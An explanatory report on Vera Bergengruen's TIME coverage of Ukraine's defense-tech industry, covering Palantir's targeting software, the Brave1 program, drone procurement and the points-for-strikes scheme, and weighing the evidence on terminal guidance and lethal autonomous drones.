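# Vera Bergengruen's reporting on drones, autonomy and Ukraine's defense-tech industry

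## What did Vera Bergengruen report about Ukraine's war technology, and how?

Vera Bergengruen covered the technology of the war in Ukraine for TIME from 2022 to 2024. In her main article, *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (2024), she described how Ukraine's government invited foreign companies to test their products in combat, and she asked what would follow if private firms came to hold so much military technology. Drones appear throughout the article, but it is mostly about software companies and their dealings with the state.

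Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, backed a separatist war in the country's east, and launched a full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022. Its army failed to take the capital, Kyiv, that spring. When Bergengruen's article came out two years later, the war was at a stalemate, and she noted that both sides were still fighting with artillery and tanks.

### Some basic terms

Much of the fighting now involves FPV ("first-person view") drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed, often straight into the target. The pilot usually needs a radio link to do this, and a drone that loses the link will probably miss. Both armies therefore use jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation.

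This weakness is one reason for putting more software on board. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so losing the signal near the end matters less. A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many systems fall between remote control and full autonomy, and companies loosely call a good number of them "autonomous", so it helps to ask whether a person or the software picked the target.

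Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a surveillance drone films a truck, an analyst identifies it as Russian, an officer decides to hit it, a crew flies an FPV drone into it, and another drone films the wreck. Software can take over part of any of these steps. Decision-support software analyzes data before the strike and proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides. If a person must approve each attack, there is a "human in the loop."

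The military AI that Bergengruen saw up close was decision-support software. Her cover story never mentions FPV drones by name, and it discusses drones mostly in connection with investors and manufacturers. These drones are part of what the industry calls defense tech, military products made largely by startups and commercial technology firms instead of traditional arms makers.

### From online campaigns to software for war

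Bergengruen began at the Miami Herald, her hometown paper, and its parent company McClatchy, where she covered hurricanes, Congress, the Pentagon and the White House. She also worked on the Panama Papers, a Pulitzer-winning investigation of offshore finance. She then covered national security for BuzzFeed News before joining TIME. In September 2024 she moved to the Wall Street Journal's national security team, according to a Journal memo published in *WSJ hires Bergengruen as DC reporter* (Roush, 2024).

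When Russia invaded, Bergengruen covered online disinformation and national security for TIME, and her first substantial piece on Ukraine's technology fits that beat. *‘It’s Our Home Turf.’ The Man On Ukraine’s Digital Frontline* (March 2022) profiles Mykhailo Fedorov, the 31-year-old minister of digital transformation, who spoke to her by video call, through a translator, from somewhere near Kyiv. Its main claim is that Fedorov and a generation of young entrepreneurs were inventing a new way to fight a war online. As evidence, she cites a volunteer "IT Army" of more than 300,000 people, a cryptocurrency fund that had raised over $63 million for the military, and a campaign of public appeals that pushed Apple, Google and others to restrict their services in Russia. The piece does not discuss drones or AI.

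The profile opens with Fedorov's request to Elon Musk on Twitter for help with internet access. Less than 48 hours later, Fedorov posted a photo of a truckload of Starlink satellite dishes. He told Bergengruen that talks between the two sides were already well advanced before the tweet.

She discussed the same material on the radio program Fresh Air on March 31, in NPR's *Ukraine is inventing a new way to fight on the digital battlefield*, and was more openly skeptical in places. She said the "Ghost of Kyiv," a fighter pilot famous for shooting down Russian planes, was probably not real. She compared the IT Army to a guerrilla force and recalled that when she asked the ministry how many targets it had given the volunteers and how many letters it had sent to companies, it had no full count. She still gave Fedorov's public shaming much of the credit for the companies' quick retreat from Russia,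 which is slightly at odds with her own finding that private talks had often come first.

By the autumn of 2023 her subject had changed. Within two weeks that November she published three pieces about what Ukrainian agencies were doing with data and foreign software:

- On November 2, Bergengruen (2023), in *Ukraine Is Using AI to Help Clear Millions of Landmines*, described a platform that the Economy Ministry had built with Palantir, an American data-analytics company, to decide which mined land to clear first.
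- On November 6 came an interview with the prosecutor general, Andriy Kostin, about crowd-sourced evidence, *How Ukraine is Pioneering New Ways to Prosecute War Crimes* (2023).
- On November 14, Bergengruen (2023), in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, reported that Ukraine's use of the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI had spread far beyond identifying Russian soldiers.

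The cover story followed on February 8, 2024, and drew on all three. It ran in print as *The War Lab* (2024) in the issue dated February 26, with Leslie Dickstein and Simmone Shah as contributing reporters. Bergengruen mainly argued that Ukraine had turned its need for help into a policy. She reported that its officials were marketing the front to the world's technology companies as a test site and hoped to emerge from the war with their own technology industry, partly through Brave1, a government platform where developers pitch military products. She later discussed the story on podcasts, including Angry Planet's *How Palantir Is Using AI in Ukraine*, whose hosts also asked what would happen to facial recognition after the war.

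Fedorov appears in both Bergengruen's early and later reporting. In 2022, he spoke to her from a darkened bunker over a bad connection while his team lobbied companies on Twitter. When she visited his office in October 2023, he had just finished a regular call with Microsoft and was about to meet executives from Google. Her coverage shifted from persuasion to software and weapons at least partly because his ministry's focus did.

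### How she reported the cover story

In October 2023 Bergengruen met a London-based Palantir employee at the airport in Krakow, Poland. Two armored cars took them to the border and on to Kyiv, with emergency medical kits and a former Polish special forces driver who goes by Horse. She does not say who arranged or paid for the cars. In Kyiv she visited one of the co-working spaces where Palantir's local team of fewer than a dozen people works with Ukrainian officials. There she saw three men with cropped hair and cargo pants go into a meeting with the company, in a room reserved under a false name.

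A Ukrainian engineer at Palantir showed Bergengruen how the software searches battlefield data from drones, satellites, radar and people on the ground. She also met more than a dozen Ukrainian officials, many of whom gave demonstrations. An education official had dashboards of schools under air-raid alerts. The economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, demonstrated the demining platform on a laptop, a scene that also opens the November article. Bergengruen also interviewed Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, several other Palantir executives, and investors in Ukrainian startups.

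This access let her report details that a reporter in Washington would have missed. She described how small and secretive Palantir's operation was. She also heard a senior Palantir executive say, after a meeting with officials, that the Ukrainians' message had changed to "you're lucky to be here." That remark, which no press office would have issued, is good evidence that Kyiv had begun to choose among the companies that wanted access to its front.

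Her articles make clear that nearly everyone who gave a demonstration had something to sell. Palantir, she wrote, gave Ukraine its software for free because it was keen to show what the software could do, and it was using the war to counter its reputation as a shadowy spy contractor. Ukraine wanted investment. Clearview, which was also working for free, had a reputation to repair after privacy rulings against it in several European countries.

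It is harder to judge from them how well the software worked. A demonstration shows that a program runs and what its makers want it to do, but not how often it picks the wrong target or what an officer would have done without it. The cover story has no scene at the front and quotes no Ukrainian soldiers, who could best have answered those questions. Most of its strong claims about performance come from interested parties, and Bergengruen generally labels them as such. The claim that Palantir is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" comes from Karp, and the claim that its models improve with each strike comes from the company. Karp sounded more modest in a later interview, United24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026), where he credited the Ukrainian teams who made foreign technology useful in wartime. In a few places Bergengruen sounds enthusiastic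 herself, as when she calls the progress since Karp's first visit "striking."

The demining article, by contrast, included outside practitioners who were not selling the platform. Paul Heslop, who runs the United Nations' mine-action work in Ukraine, expected the country's methods to change demining everywhere. Pete Smith of the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, also valued the data but told TIME that there was "no silver bullet" and that clearance remained slow and expensive. TIME still had to correct the article five days after publication because it had described Palantir's AIP as a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, when AIP is a platform that connects such models to private data. The error is small, and perhaps typical of someone who knows a product mainly from a demonstration.

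The people she wrote about also had uses for the coverage. Svyrydenko's ministry had already shown a demo of the demining project at an international donor conference, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's announcement, *Artificial intelligence to help demining Ukraine* (2023). A week after Bergengruen's article appeared, the ministry published a summary of it, *Ukraine will be able to export new demining technologies in the future* (2023), which credited "the influential American publication" by name. Palantir hosts an April 2023 article from The Telegraph (2023) about its Ukrainian work on its website. Bergengruen's access therefore came from people who expected to gain from the result, though this doesn't make her reporting wrong.

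### The critics she quoted

Bergengruen included criticism of the technology and companies she covered. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that the new tools could spread, and asked what happens when the companies in Ukraine stop sharing American goals. Amnesty International had accused Palantir of dodging its responsibility for human rights, a complaint about the tracking of migrants and asylum seekers, not about Ukraine. In the Clearview article, Bergengruen quoted Tetiana Avdieieva, a human-rights lawyer in Kyiv, and Juan Espindola, a researcher in Mexico, who both feared that wartime surveillance would continue after the war.

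These objections mostly concern the technology's power and tend to assume that it works. The only critic named in the cover story who doubted that it was making much difference on the battlefield was Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who had told a defense conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much." The article has no follow-up from him or from anyone at the front who could say whether he was right. Bergengruen also reported, in one sentence, that other skeptics, whom she did not name, thought AI tools had little effect on a grinding war of attrition.

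### What others wrote for TIME

Other writers also covered Ukraine's weapons for TIME in these years, and their work is easily mistaken for Bergengruen's. Simon Shuster wrote the magazine's articles on Ukrainian arms production and on drones. Bruno Maçães, a writer and former Portuguese minister, wrote the 2023 article about Palantir and the future of warfare. Bergengruen's cover story links to that article when it explains one of the company's tools.

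Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Will Roper, a former head of acquisition for the US Air Force, wrote the essay *Ukraine Shows How Drones Are Changing Warfare*. Schmidt also appears in Bergengruen's cover story, where he praises the volume of innovation at the front. She identifies him as one of the investors who had together put more than $10 million into D3, an accelerator for military startups in Kyiv.

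## How did Ukraine build a defense-tech industry, and how fast did it innovate?

In the first months of the invasion, Ukrainian officials took whatever anyone offered. Bergengruen lists cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, facial-recognition software from Clearview, and experimental drones, cameras and jamming kits from companies of every size. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," said Alex Bornyakov, Fedorov's deputy. By the summer of 2022 the ministry wanted a longer-term plan and, using Israel as a model, decided to build a technology industry that could help win the war and support the economy afterward. Ukraine already had about 300,000 tech workers, many of whom had worked for American firms before the war.

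### From donations to investment

In July 2022, at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Lugano, Switzerland, officials began arguing that anyone who wanted to help Ukraine should invest in it. Silicon Valley investors launched the Blue and Yellow Heritage Fund for Ukrainian startups, and its founding partner, John Frankel, said it was "not a charity" and that he expected a high return. Fedorov and Bornyakov then extended tax breaks to defense-tech companies and organized "trade missions" to conferences in London, San Francisco, Dubai and elsewhere.

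Bergengruen's account focuses mostly on salesmanship. She leaves out a rule change that probably mattered at least as much. Bornyakov described it in a 2023 interview with The Record, *Ukraine’s deputy minister of digital transformation on building a military tech sector*. He said that before the invasion Ukraine had almost no private arms makers, and the state capped their profit on a military product at 1%. The government raised the cap to 25%, which left companies some money for research. It also cut red tape. Under the old rules, a company needed insurance to start mass production but couldn't get it until production had started.

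Donations also helped the industry more than the new pitch implied. Fedorov launched the Army of Drones in 2022 with the General Staff and the government's fundraising platform. The program first used donors' money to buy surveillance drones because soldiers kept asking for them, then offered local manufacturers funding and quick certification. Ukraine therefore had a young drone industry, with the state as a customer, before Brave1 opened at the end of April 2023.

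By then the ministry had more ideas than it could handle. Bornyakov told Bergengruen that "we were bombarded" by startups that each had a plan to win the war. Officials created Brave1 to sort through the proposals.

### One weapon's path through Brave1

When The Record asked Bornyakov for a success story, he chose a wheeled robotic machine-gun turret that a soldier can operate from a trench. Its makers applied through the Brave1 website, where every government body that the idea might affect, including the defense ministry, reads and comments on the application. In the past, they would have had to look for "relatives or friends of friends" to introduce them to the right official. The reviewers made the turret a priority, which put it on a fast track to certification. Bornyakov said that certification took around two months instead of the usual three to five years, and that the first dozens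 of turrets had already reached the front.

Developers who still need to build a prototype can apply for a grant. Bornyakov did not say whether the turret's makers took one. In 2026 the usual grants ranged from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (roughly $11,000 to $180,000), depending on the technology's maturity, according to the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. Applicants for EU-funded grants go through a compliance review and a defense assessment, then pitch to a committee that includes the defense ministry and the General Staff, according to EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech*.

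Drones go through two rounds of testing. A drone that does well on a test range goes to battalions at the front. They use it and report back, and the makers adjust the design. If it succeeds again, the state buys it and mass production can begin.

Companies can also skip all of this. Bornyakov knew of makers who built perhaps 50 drones a month for a single battalion and did not want to grow, and he was happy to leave them alone. But nobody else learned from these private arrangements. An officer might discover that a drone worked very well, while the General Staff had never heard of the drone or the officer. Brave1 was supposed to spread that knowledge as well as hand out money.

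### Why submissions don't measure military effect

Bergengruen reported that Brave1 had received more than 1,145 submissions and that hundreds were in battlefield tests, both figures from Fedorov's office. Bornyakov had counted more than 650 applications in 2023. The platform listed 1,600 "developments" a year after its launch, according to Ukrinform's *More than 1,600 developments registered on Brave1 platform*. By December 30, 2025, it listed nearly 4,900 from over 2,350 developers, according to ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025). The increase is clearly large, but the growth rate is uncertain because officials switched from counting applications to counting registered developments.

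These numbers measure interest. A submission may be a working drone, a software patch or a sketch, and many go no further. In an early count reported by the Odessa Journal, 305 of 583 projects had passed the military's review, and another 19 were close to signing contracts worth $315,000. Even a signed contract is little evidence of a product's effect on the war. To judge that, you would need to know how many units use the product, how often it works under jamming, and whether it does better than what they had before.

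State auditors reviewed the program in 2025. ArmyInform carried the digital ministry's summary of their findings, which said the grants had "proven" their effectiveness. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua (2025) quoted the auditors more fully. They counted 437 Brave1 grant contracts worth 745 million hryvnias (about $17 million) and wrote that "some" of the funded developments had received official codes for military supply and were in use in combat. They also found managerial shortcomings that held the system back. Some Brave1 products clearly reach soldiers, but the audit doesn't show that anything close to 4,900 do.

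The program began with startups and ordinary citizens, but it has since grown and turned to large contractors as well. By mid-2026 the defense ministry put total grants at over 5.8 billion hryvnias (about $130 million), more than double the December figure. It had signed agreements with Airbus and the Swedish arms maker Saab, and it was co-financing six Ukrainian manufacturers of explosives. The ministry said that without large contractors it risked losing knowledge and opportunities.

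### Foreign money and the "Tested in Ukraine" label

Bergengruen found the commercial side of this industry at Unit City, an "innovation park" in Kyiv on the site of a Soviet motorcycle factory. One of its tenants is D3 (Dare to Defend Democracy), the accelerator that Schmidt had helped fund. The German drone maker Quantum Systems had just announced a research center in Kyiv, and the Turkish drone maker Baykar was investing nearly $100 million in a research and manufacturing center due by 2025.

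Companies had a commercial reason to come to Ukraine. Deborah Fairlamb, co-founder of the investment fund Green Flag Ventures, told Bergengruen that at a recent European defense conference "no one would even look at a product" that didn't have "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. Her fund invests in Ukrainian startups, so she gains if buyers believe this. The label is also vague, since it shows only that someone took the product to Ukraine, not how many military units tried it or whether they wanted more. The government has nevertheless turned such testing into a service. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, France to Launch Joint Defense-Tech Startup Grant Program* reports that Bornyakov, by then acting digital minister, announced a Franco-Ukrainian grant program that includes trials in real conditions through a platform called Test in Ukraine.

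Private investment has remained fairly small. More than 50 Ukrainian defense startups raised over $105 million in 2025, including grants, according to the digital ministry (dev.ua, *Ukrainian defense startups raised over $105 million in 2025*, 2025). In 2026 the defense ministry set aside about $112 million to buy mid-range strike drones for a single campaign against Russian supply lines. Most of these companies depend far more on state orders than on foreign venture capital.

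Schmidt went from investor to supplier. His company Perennial Autonomy developed the Hornet, the main drone in that campaign, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s most effective defense minister?* (2026).

### How fast is the innovation?

Ukraine can innovate quickly, the argument goes, because a drone crew can tell the manufacturer what went wrong this week, and the manufacturer can change the next batch. In peacetime, an arms maker may wait years to learn how its product fails in combat. The armed forces told Bergengruen that they had a software engineer with each battalion, which would speed up the feedback further. The Kyiv Independent, for example, credits the close ties between the Hornet's maker and Ukrainian units for quick changes such as adding Starlink communications.

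Bergengruen quotes Jorritt Kaminga of RAIN, a defense-AI research firm, on Ukraine's "constant, quick reiteration," but she doesn't say how long one round takes. Most of the figures officials have given measure how fast Ukraine approves, buys or delivers weapons, which can be quick even when the weapons aren't improving. The turret's two months were for certification. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Times (2025) that contracts that once took months now took about two weeks, and Fedorov has said that deliveries take about 10 days on average.

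Fiber-optic drones offer better evidence. They trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's signal, so jamming doesn't affect them. Russia used them first, but by March 2025 more than ten Ukrainian companies were making them and had produced hundreds of thousands, Fedorov told Urbancik in *Ukraine's drone tech crucial to frontline superiority, digital transformation minister says*. That is an impressive response if the minister's figure is right, but Russian engineers evidently have a feedback loop of their own, which can limit how much Ukraine gains by innovating quickly. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, judged in spring 2026 that the two sides' drone forces were at "relative parity at the tactical level," according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). He also said that Ukraine was working to "restore" its superiority, so it had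 presumably lost some of it.

Output is easier to measure than improvement, although most of these numbers also come from interested parties. One factory owned by the Ukrainian company Skyfall can make around 4,000 of its heavy Vampire bombers a month. Fedorov said in 2025 that Ukraine made about 95% of the drones its forces used. But some key components still came from China, Europe or the United States, so "made in Ukraine" often means Ukrainians assembled the drone and wrote its software. A foreign supplier could slow production regardless of what Brave1 does.

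Procurement is the other big constraint. State auditors found that more than half of the government's contracts for Ukrainian-made unmanned systems in 2024 and the first half of 2025 broke procurement law, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement*. A ministry buying in a hurry during a war will break some rules, and a breach doesn't necessarily mean a loss. But Hromadske's *Secret audits show Ukraine lost $1.2 billion to fraud, waste* describes classified reviews, obtained by The New York Times, that estimated losses from fraud, waste and mismanagement across defense procurement at about $1.2 billion in 2024. Eighteen companies won new deals after defaulting on old ones, and six of those had never fulfilled a contract, which took money from manufacturers that might have delivered.

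### Points for confirmed strikes

After Bergengruen's cover story, Ukraine introduced its most unusual answer to slow procurement, a bonus program in which drone units earn points for the targets they hit and spend the points on new equipment. Her TIME colleague Shuster (2025) described the program in *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*.

A crew films its strike and uploads the footage to Delta, the military's data network. Reviewers check it, and by 2026 they wanted at least two videos of each hit. An official board adds up the points at the end of each month. When Shuster met Fedorov in spring 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing a soldier earned six. A unit could trade 43 points for a Vampire drone on Brave1's online marketplace. About 130 brigades had access by October 2025.

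The program sends equipment to crews that have shown they can use it, and commanders can steer those crews by changing the prices. It also gives the ministry a record of which products units choose for themselves, which is a much better guide to quality than the number of submissions. A senior American officer told Shuster that the US Army can take years to order, receive and deploy a new weapon, and that the Ukrainians had cut this to about a week.

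Starting the program took longer. Fedorov proposed it in the summer of 2023, but he said the generals thought it was "insane." Nearly a year passed before he could present it to Zelensky, who ordered the generals to go ahead. The program began in August 2024.

It is hard to say whether the points program has made Ukraine's drone force deadlier, because nobody has separated its effect from everything else that changed. Fedorov told Shuster that raising the reward for hitting a soldier from four points to six had doubled the "kill count" in a month. He later reported more than 18,000 verified hits on Russian personnel in September 2025, twice the total of a year before. But in September 2024 the program was only in its second month and some of the best units were refusing to join, so part of the increase may come from more units sending in videos. Russia had also changed its tactics. Hrytseniuk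 told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled their vehicles back and were sending small groups of infantry forward, which gave drone crews more soldiers to hit and fewer tanks. In autumn 2025 officials raised the reward for a soldier again, to 12 points. The points probably did affect what crews aimed at.

Soldiers have also objected. Pavlo Yelizarov, commander of the unit Lasar's Group, told Shuster that a professional army should have its own ways to judge strikes and hand out drones, without relying on a game that civilians designed. He also worried that public rankings told the Russians which units to attack first. His group joined anyway at the end of 2024, and he conceded that the game had made drone warfare more efficient. Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, legal scholars at West Point, argued that having to document each strike could reinforce discipline, but that the scores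 could numb crews to killing or skew their priorities.

### Fedorov's promotion and dismissal

Zelensky offered Fedorov the defense ministry on January 2, 2026, according to AFP's *Zelensky says wants to replace Ukraine's defence minister* (2026). Fedorov had spent three years building a faster route around the military bureaucracy, and when he took over that month, he became responsible for much of it. He persuaded Musk to restrict unauthorized Russian use of Starlink at the front, launched the campaign against Russian supply lines, and announced higher pay and fixed-term contracts for infantry.

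Fedorov lasted six months as defense minister. On July 15 Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be part of the new government, citing his conflict with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi (Nieczypor, *Zelensky vs Fedorov*, 2026). Slow reform of the draft was another stated complaint, which Nieczypor treats as a pretext. Zelensky told lawmakers that the two men saw the war differently and that Fedorov had not coordinated purchases with the General Staff, according to sources cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov stopped rubber-stamping the General Staff’s requests* (2026). The dispute was notably over purchases of artillery shells, according to Small Wars Journal's *Kyiv’s Costly Reshuffle* (2026).

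Fedorov replied that Syrskyi had blocked his reforms and had not adapted to a changed war. Syrskyi denied it, writing that the General Staff "has never opposed the ministry" (Arhirova and Hatton, 2026, *Tech innovator and old guard general are focus of Ukraine's political crisis*). Their quarrel was partly personal and partly about who decides what the army buys, an old question that Brave1 had never settled. Bornyakov had complained in 2023 that useful drones reached the front without the General Staff's knowledge, and three years later the General Staff's supporters could make much the same complaint about the minister.

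Soldiers and veterans joined street protests against Fedorov's dismissal. Yevhen Khmara, a former special forces commander in Ukraine's security service, became acting defense minister on July 20 (Orlova, *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine’s Defense Ministry*, 2026). A day later Zelensky also dismissed Syrskyi and replaced him with Mykhailo Drapatyi, a general who had backed Fedorov (The Insider, *Zelensky replaces Ukraine’s commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi*, 2026). Fedorov did not get his job back, and in an interview released on August 22 he alleged widespread corruption in the defense ministry.

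## What does the reporting show about lethal autonomy?

Bergengruen's cover story contains very little about weapons that choose their own targets. She mentions that smaller American and European companies, "many focused on autonomous drones," had set up in Kyiv, and she expects armies to hand more decisions to algorithms. She doesn't say what any of those drones could do without a pilot. With the Palantir software she describes in detail, an officer decides whether to strike.

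### Palantir's part in the kill chain

Palantir's software combines satellite, drone and ground data, and thermal images help it detect troop movements and artillery fire. Officials learned to use MetaConstellation, which uses commercial data to give a near real-time picture of an area. The software adds classified information from Ukraine and its allies, and AI models then show officers the enemy's positions and the most effective options for attacking them. The officers pass those positions to commanders at the front or decide on a strike. The software mainly finds and sorts targets, though Karp calls the whole process a digital "kill chain."

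How much an officer decides depends on how carefully they review the software's options. If the software ranks ten targets and the officer always takes the top one, the software has mostly made the choice. Bergengruen doesn't report how often officers rejected the options or how long they spent reviewing them.

Karp's claim that the software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine" is hard to test, partly because "targeting" is vague. He may have meant that Palantir helped plan most long-range strikes, or that it found most of the targets Ukraine hit with any weapon. He gave no count of strikes for either reading.

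The broader reading is doubtful because Ukraine has its own software for much of this work. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes how the military's Delta network takes in tens of terabytes of data a day and shows enemy positions on a digital map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet. Delta also has an AI-assisted video tool that helps find targets and pass them to strike units, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

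By the summer of 2026, drones caused about 95% of Russian losses along the front, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. In many of these drone strikes, a pilot in a small crew looks for the target on a video feed, and it's unclear what Palantir would contribute. This doesn't refute Karp's claim, because artillery mattered more when he made it.

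Later articles don't settle the matter either. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) says that Palantir gives the military a fuller picture of the front in near real time, but it cites Bergengruen's article for the army's use of the software. Palantir probably did help Ukraine choose targets, but the claim that it was responsible for "most" of the targeting still rests on the word of the man selling the product.

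### Who decides at each step

Suppose a Russian supply truck is driving toward the front. The table shows who would usually make each decision with four kinds of technology.

| Step | Decision-support software | Piloted FPV drone | Terminal guidance | Lethal autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the truck | Software flags it in images | A person watching video | Usually a person, sometimes with software's help | Software |
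| Identifying it as Russian | Software suggests, an analyst checks | A person | A person, sometimes with software's help | Software |
| Choosing it over other targets | Software ranks, an officer picks | An officer or the pilot | An officer or the pilot | Software, within limits people set earlier |
| Approving the attack | An officer | An officer or the pilot | An officer or the pilot, before the software takes over | Nobody approves this particular attack |
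| Steering | Depends on the weapon | The pilot | The pilot, then software | Software |
| Hitting | Depends on the weapon | The pilot, if the link holds | Software, though the pilot may adjust the path if the link holds | Software |

People still launch a lethal autonomous weapon and set the area it may search and the kinds of things it may attack. But they approve attacks on "trucks in this area" before anyone has seen the particular truck it attacks. If the driver is a farmer, no one is watching to notice.

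A drone with terminal guidance may also be out of contact when it hits, but a person has already looked at a particular truck and chosen it. Ukrainian law doesn't make this distinction because, as CSIS points out, it doesn't define autonomous weapons.

### How jamming pushes people out of the loop

A pilot can approve an attack only while the drone is sending back a picture. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200 to 300 meters, so a pilot may lose contact with the drone just before impact. Terminal guidance largely solves this problem and also helps when a hill or building blocks the signal.

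Locking onto a target helps much less when the jammers are along the front line. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said crews had trouble keeping contact with their drones from launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A pilot who loses the picture that early has no target to lock onto. To be of any use, the drone would need software that could navigate and then find something to attack, so heavier jamming makes it more tempting to let software choose the target.

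Fiber-optic drones keep the pilot in control through a cable. Both armies turned to them in 2024 and early 2025, when AI guidance still worked poorly. The cable has drawbacks, but its success shows that autonomy isn't the only way to deal with jamming.

Russia has also made flying drones more dangerous for their pilots. In July 2025, as a new Russian unit called Rubicon was hunting drone crews near the front, Fedorov told the news agency RBC-Ukraine that Ukraine wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country. He expected drones to get better at hitting targets despite jamming first, then to reach preset points without a connection, and eventually to work together in swarms. He said full autonomy might still be years away.

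### What researchers found in 2025

CSIS concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield." Software could recognize equipment, follow a moving target or fly the last stretch, but it usually didn't handle the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target. People still decided whether to attack. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year.

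The study also describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of ground robots and FPV drones destroyed Russian positions without infantry. People operated all of the robots by remote control.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was more pessimistic about the technology that June, finding that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armored vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested similar guidance for almost two years called it "raw" and said its performance was mediocre on the drones crews use at the front.

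The institute also relayed a report that seems to contradict this general picture. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert said that Russia was launching 30 to 50 new drones a day in test groups of two to six. The drones reportedly detected and selected targets themselves, with no operator to authorize the final strike. If that was right, Russia was already testing lethal autonomous weapons in combat. But the institute said it was unclear how autonomous and effective the drones were, and the report doesn't establish whether they hit anything without a person's help.

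Groups of drones get called swarms whether or not they coordinate. CSIS reserves the word for drones that communicate, make decisions and adjust together, and it found only small Ukrainian experiments with them. A new Ukrainian "mothership," which carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometers, reached battlefield trials in May 2025. Fedorov said it could find and strike targets autonomously.

At the end of 2025, The New York Times described the use in combat of the Bumblebee, an attack drone from Eric Schmidt's company. A pilot picked the target and the software then flew the attack, so this was still terminal guidance, however advanced.

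### The evidence from 2026

The most serious claim so far, which surfaced on June 10, 2026, is that Ukrainian forces tested drones that killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight once someone had switched them to "Terminator mode." The tests reportedly took place near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) said this would, "if confirmed," be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat.

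The test would have taken place a few months after Bergengruen's cover story and before CSIS wrote that there was no full autonomy on the battlefield. Both accounts could be right about ordinary practice, since an army can test a weapon in secret and decide not to use it widely. The people CSIS interviewed may not have known about the test or been free to discuss it.

*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Euromaidan Press article, concludes after more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet combines every step without a pilot. The developers and soldiers interviewed disagreed about how close the technology was. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Walrus said that both sides "already have this capability" but weren't using it widely. He expected use to grow over the next 18 months. Perhaps he meant that a prototype could do it,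 while others were thinking of a weapon a commander would trust.

Fedorov had become more confident. In June 2026, while he was still defense minister, he said that in the next step "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them," dev.ua reported. That May, after meeting Karp, he had said that foreign partners could train their models on Ukraine's war data and that Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner in return. Palantir's work in Ukraine may therefore be moving closer to autonomous weapons than anything Bergengruen saw.

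Fedorov's dismissal in July doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, interviewed him for The New York Times two weeks later. Fedorov predicted that the country's strategy would survive his departure, though he could no longer ensure that himself.

The autonomy journalists could watch in the autumn was still terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports from a field outside Kyiv where the company The Fourth Law tests its Lupynis drone. A pilot found an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road, locked onto it, and let go of the controls. The drone then flew to the car by itself. The software takes over for about the last 500 meters. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone. The head of the test team said that people select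 the targets.

That is an advance on the guidance the Institute for the Study of War described a year earlier, though a company chose the test conditions. Zelensky has warned that AI could go further and lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### How much more often do guided drones hit?

Supporters of terminal guidance often cite hit rates. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. Elsewhere in its study, CSIS puts the usual rate at 10 to 20% and says autonomous navigation raises it to 70 or 80%, which it describes as making missions three to four times more likely to succeed.

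These numbers are not all consistent. Going from a 20% hit rate to 80% is a fourfold gain, but going from 10% to 80% is an eightfold gain. A skilled pilot who already hits 30% of the time cannot improve fourfold, since that would mean a hit rate of 120%. Reaching 80% would be an improvement of about 2.7 times for that pilot, and only 1.6 times for one who starts at 50%. Any claim of "four times the hits" therefore needs a starting hit rate. The largest gains probably go to crews with little training, which could still matter a great deal to an army short of experienced pilots, especially as soldiers can learn to use these functions in a day or less.

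The hit rate also depends on which flights people count. If they start counting when the software locks onto a target, they leave out every drone that jamming brought down on the way. This could explain why CSIS's interviewees agreed on 70 to 80% while the manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War was unimpressed. The manufacturer said that crews struggled to get their drones within range of a target. The term "hit" is also loose, since drone operators expect to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

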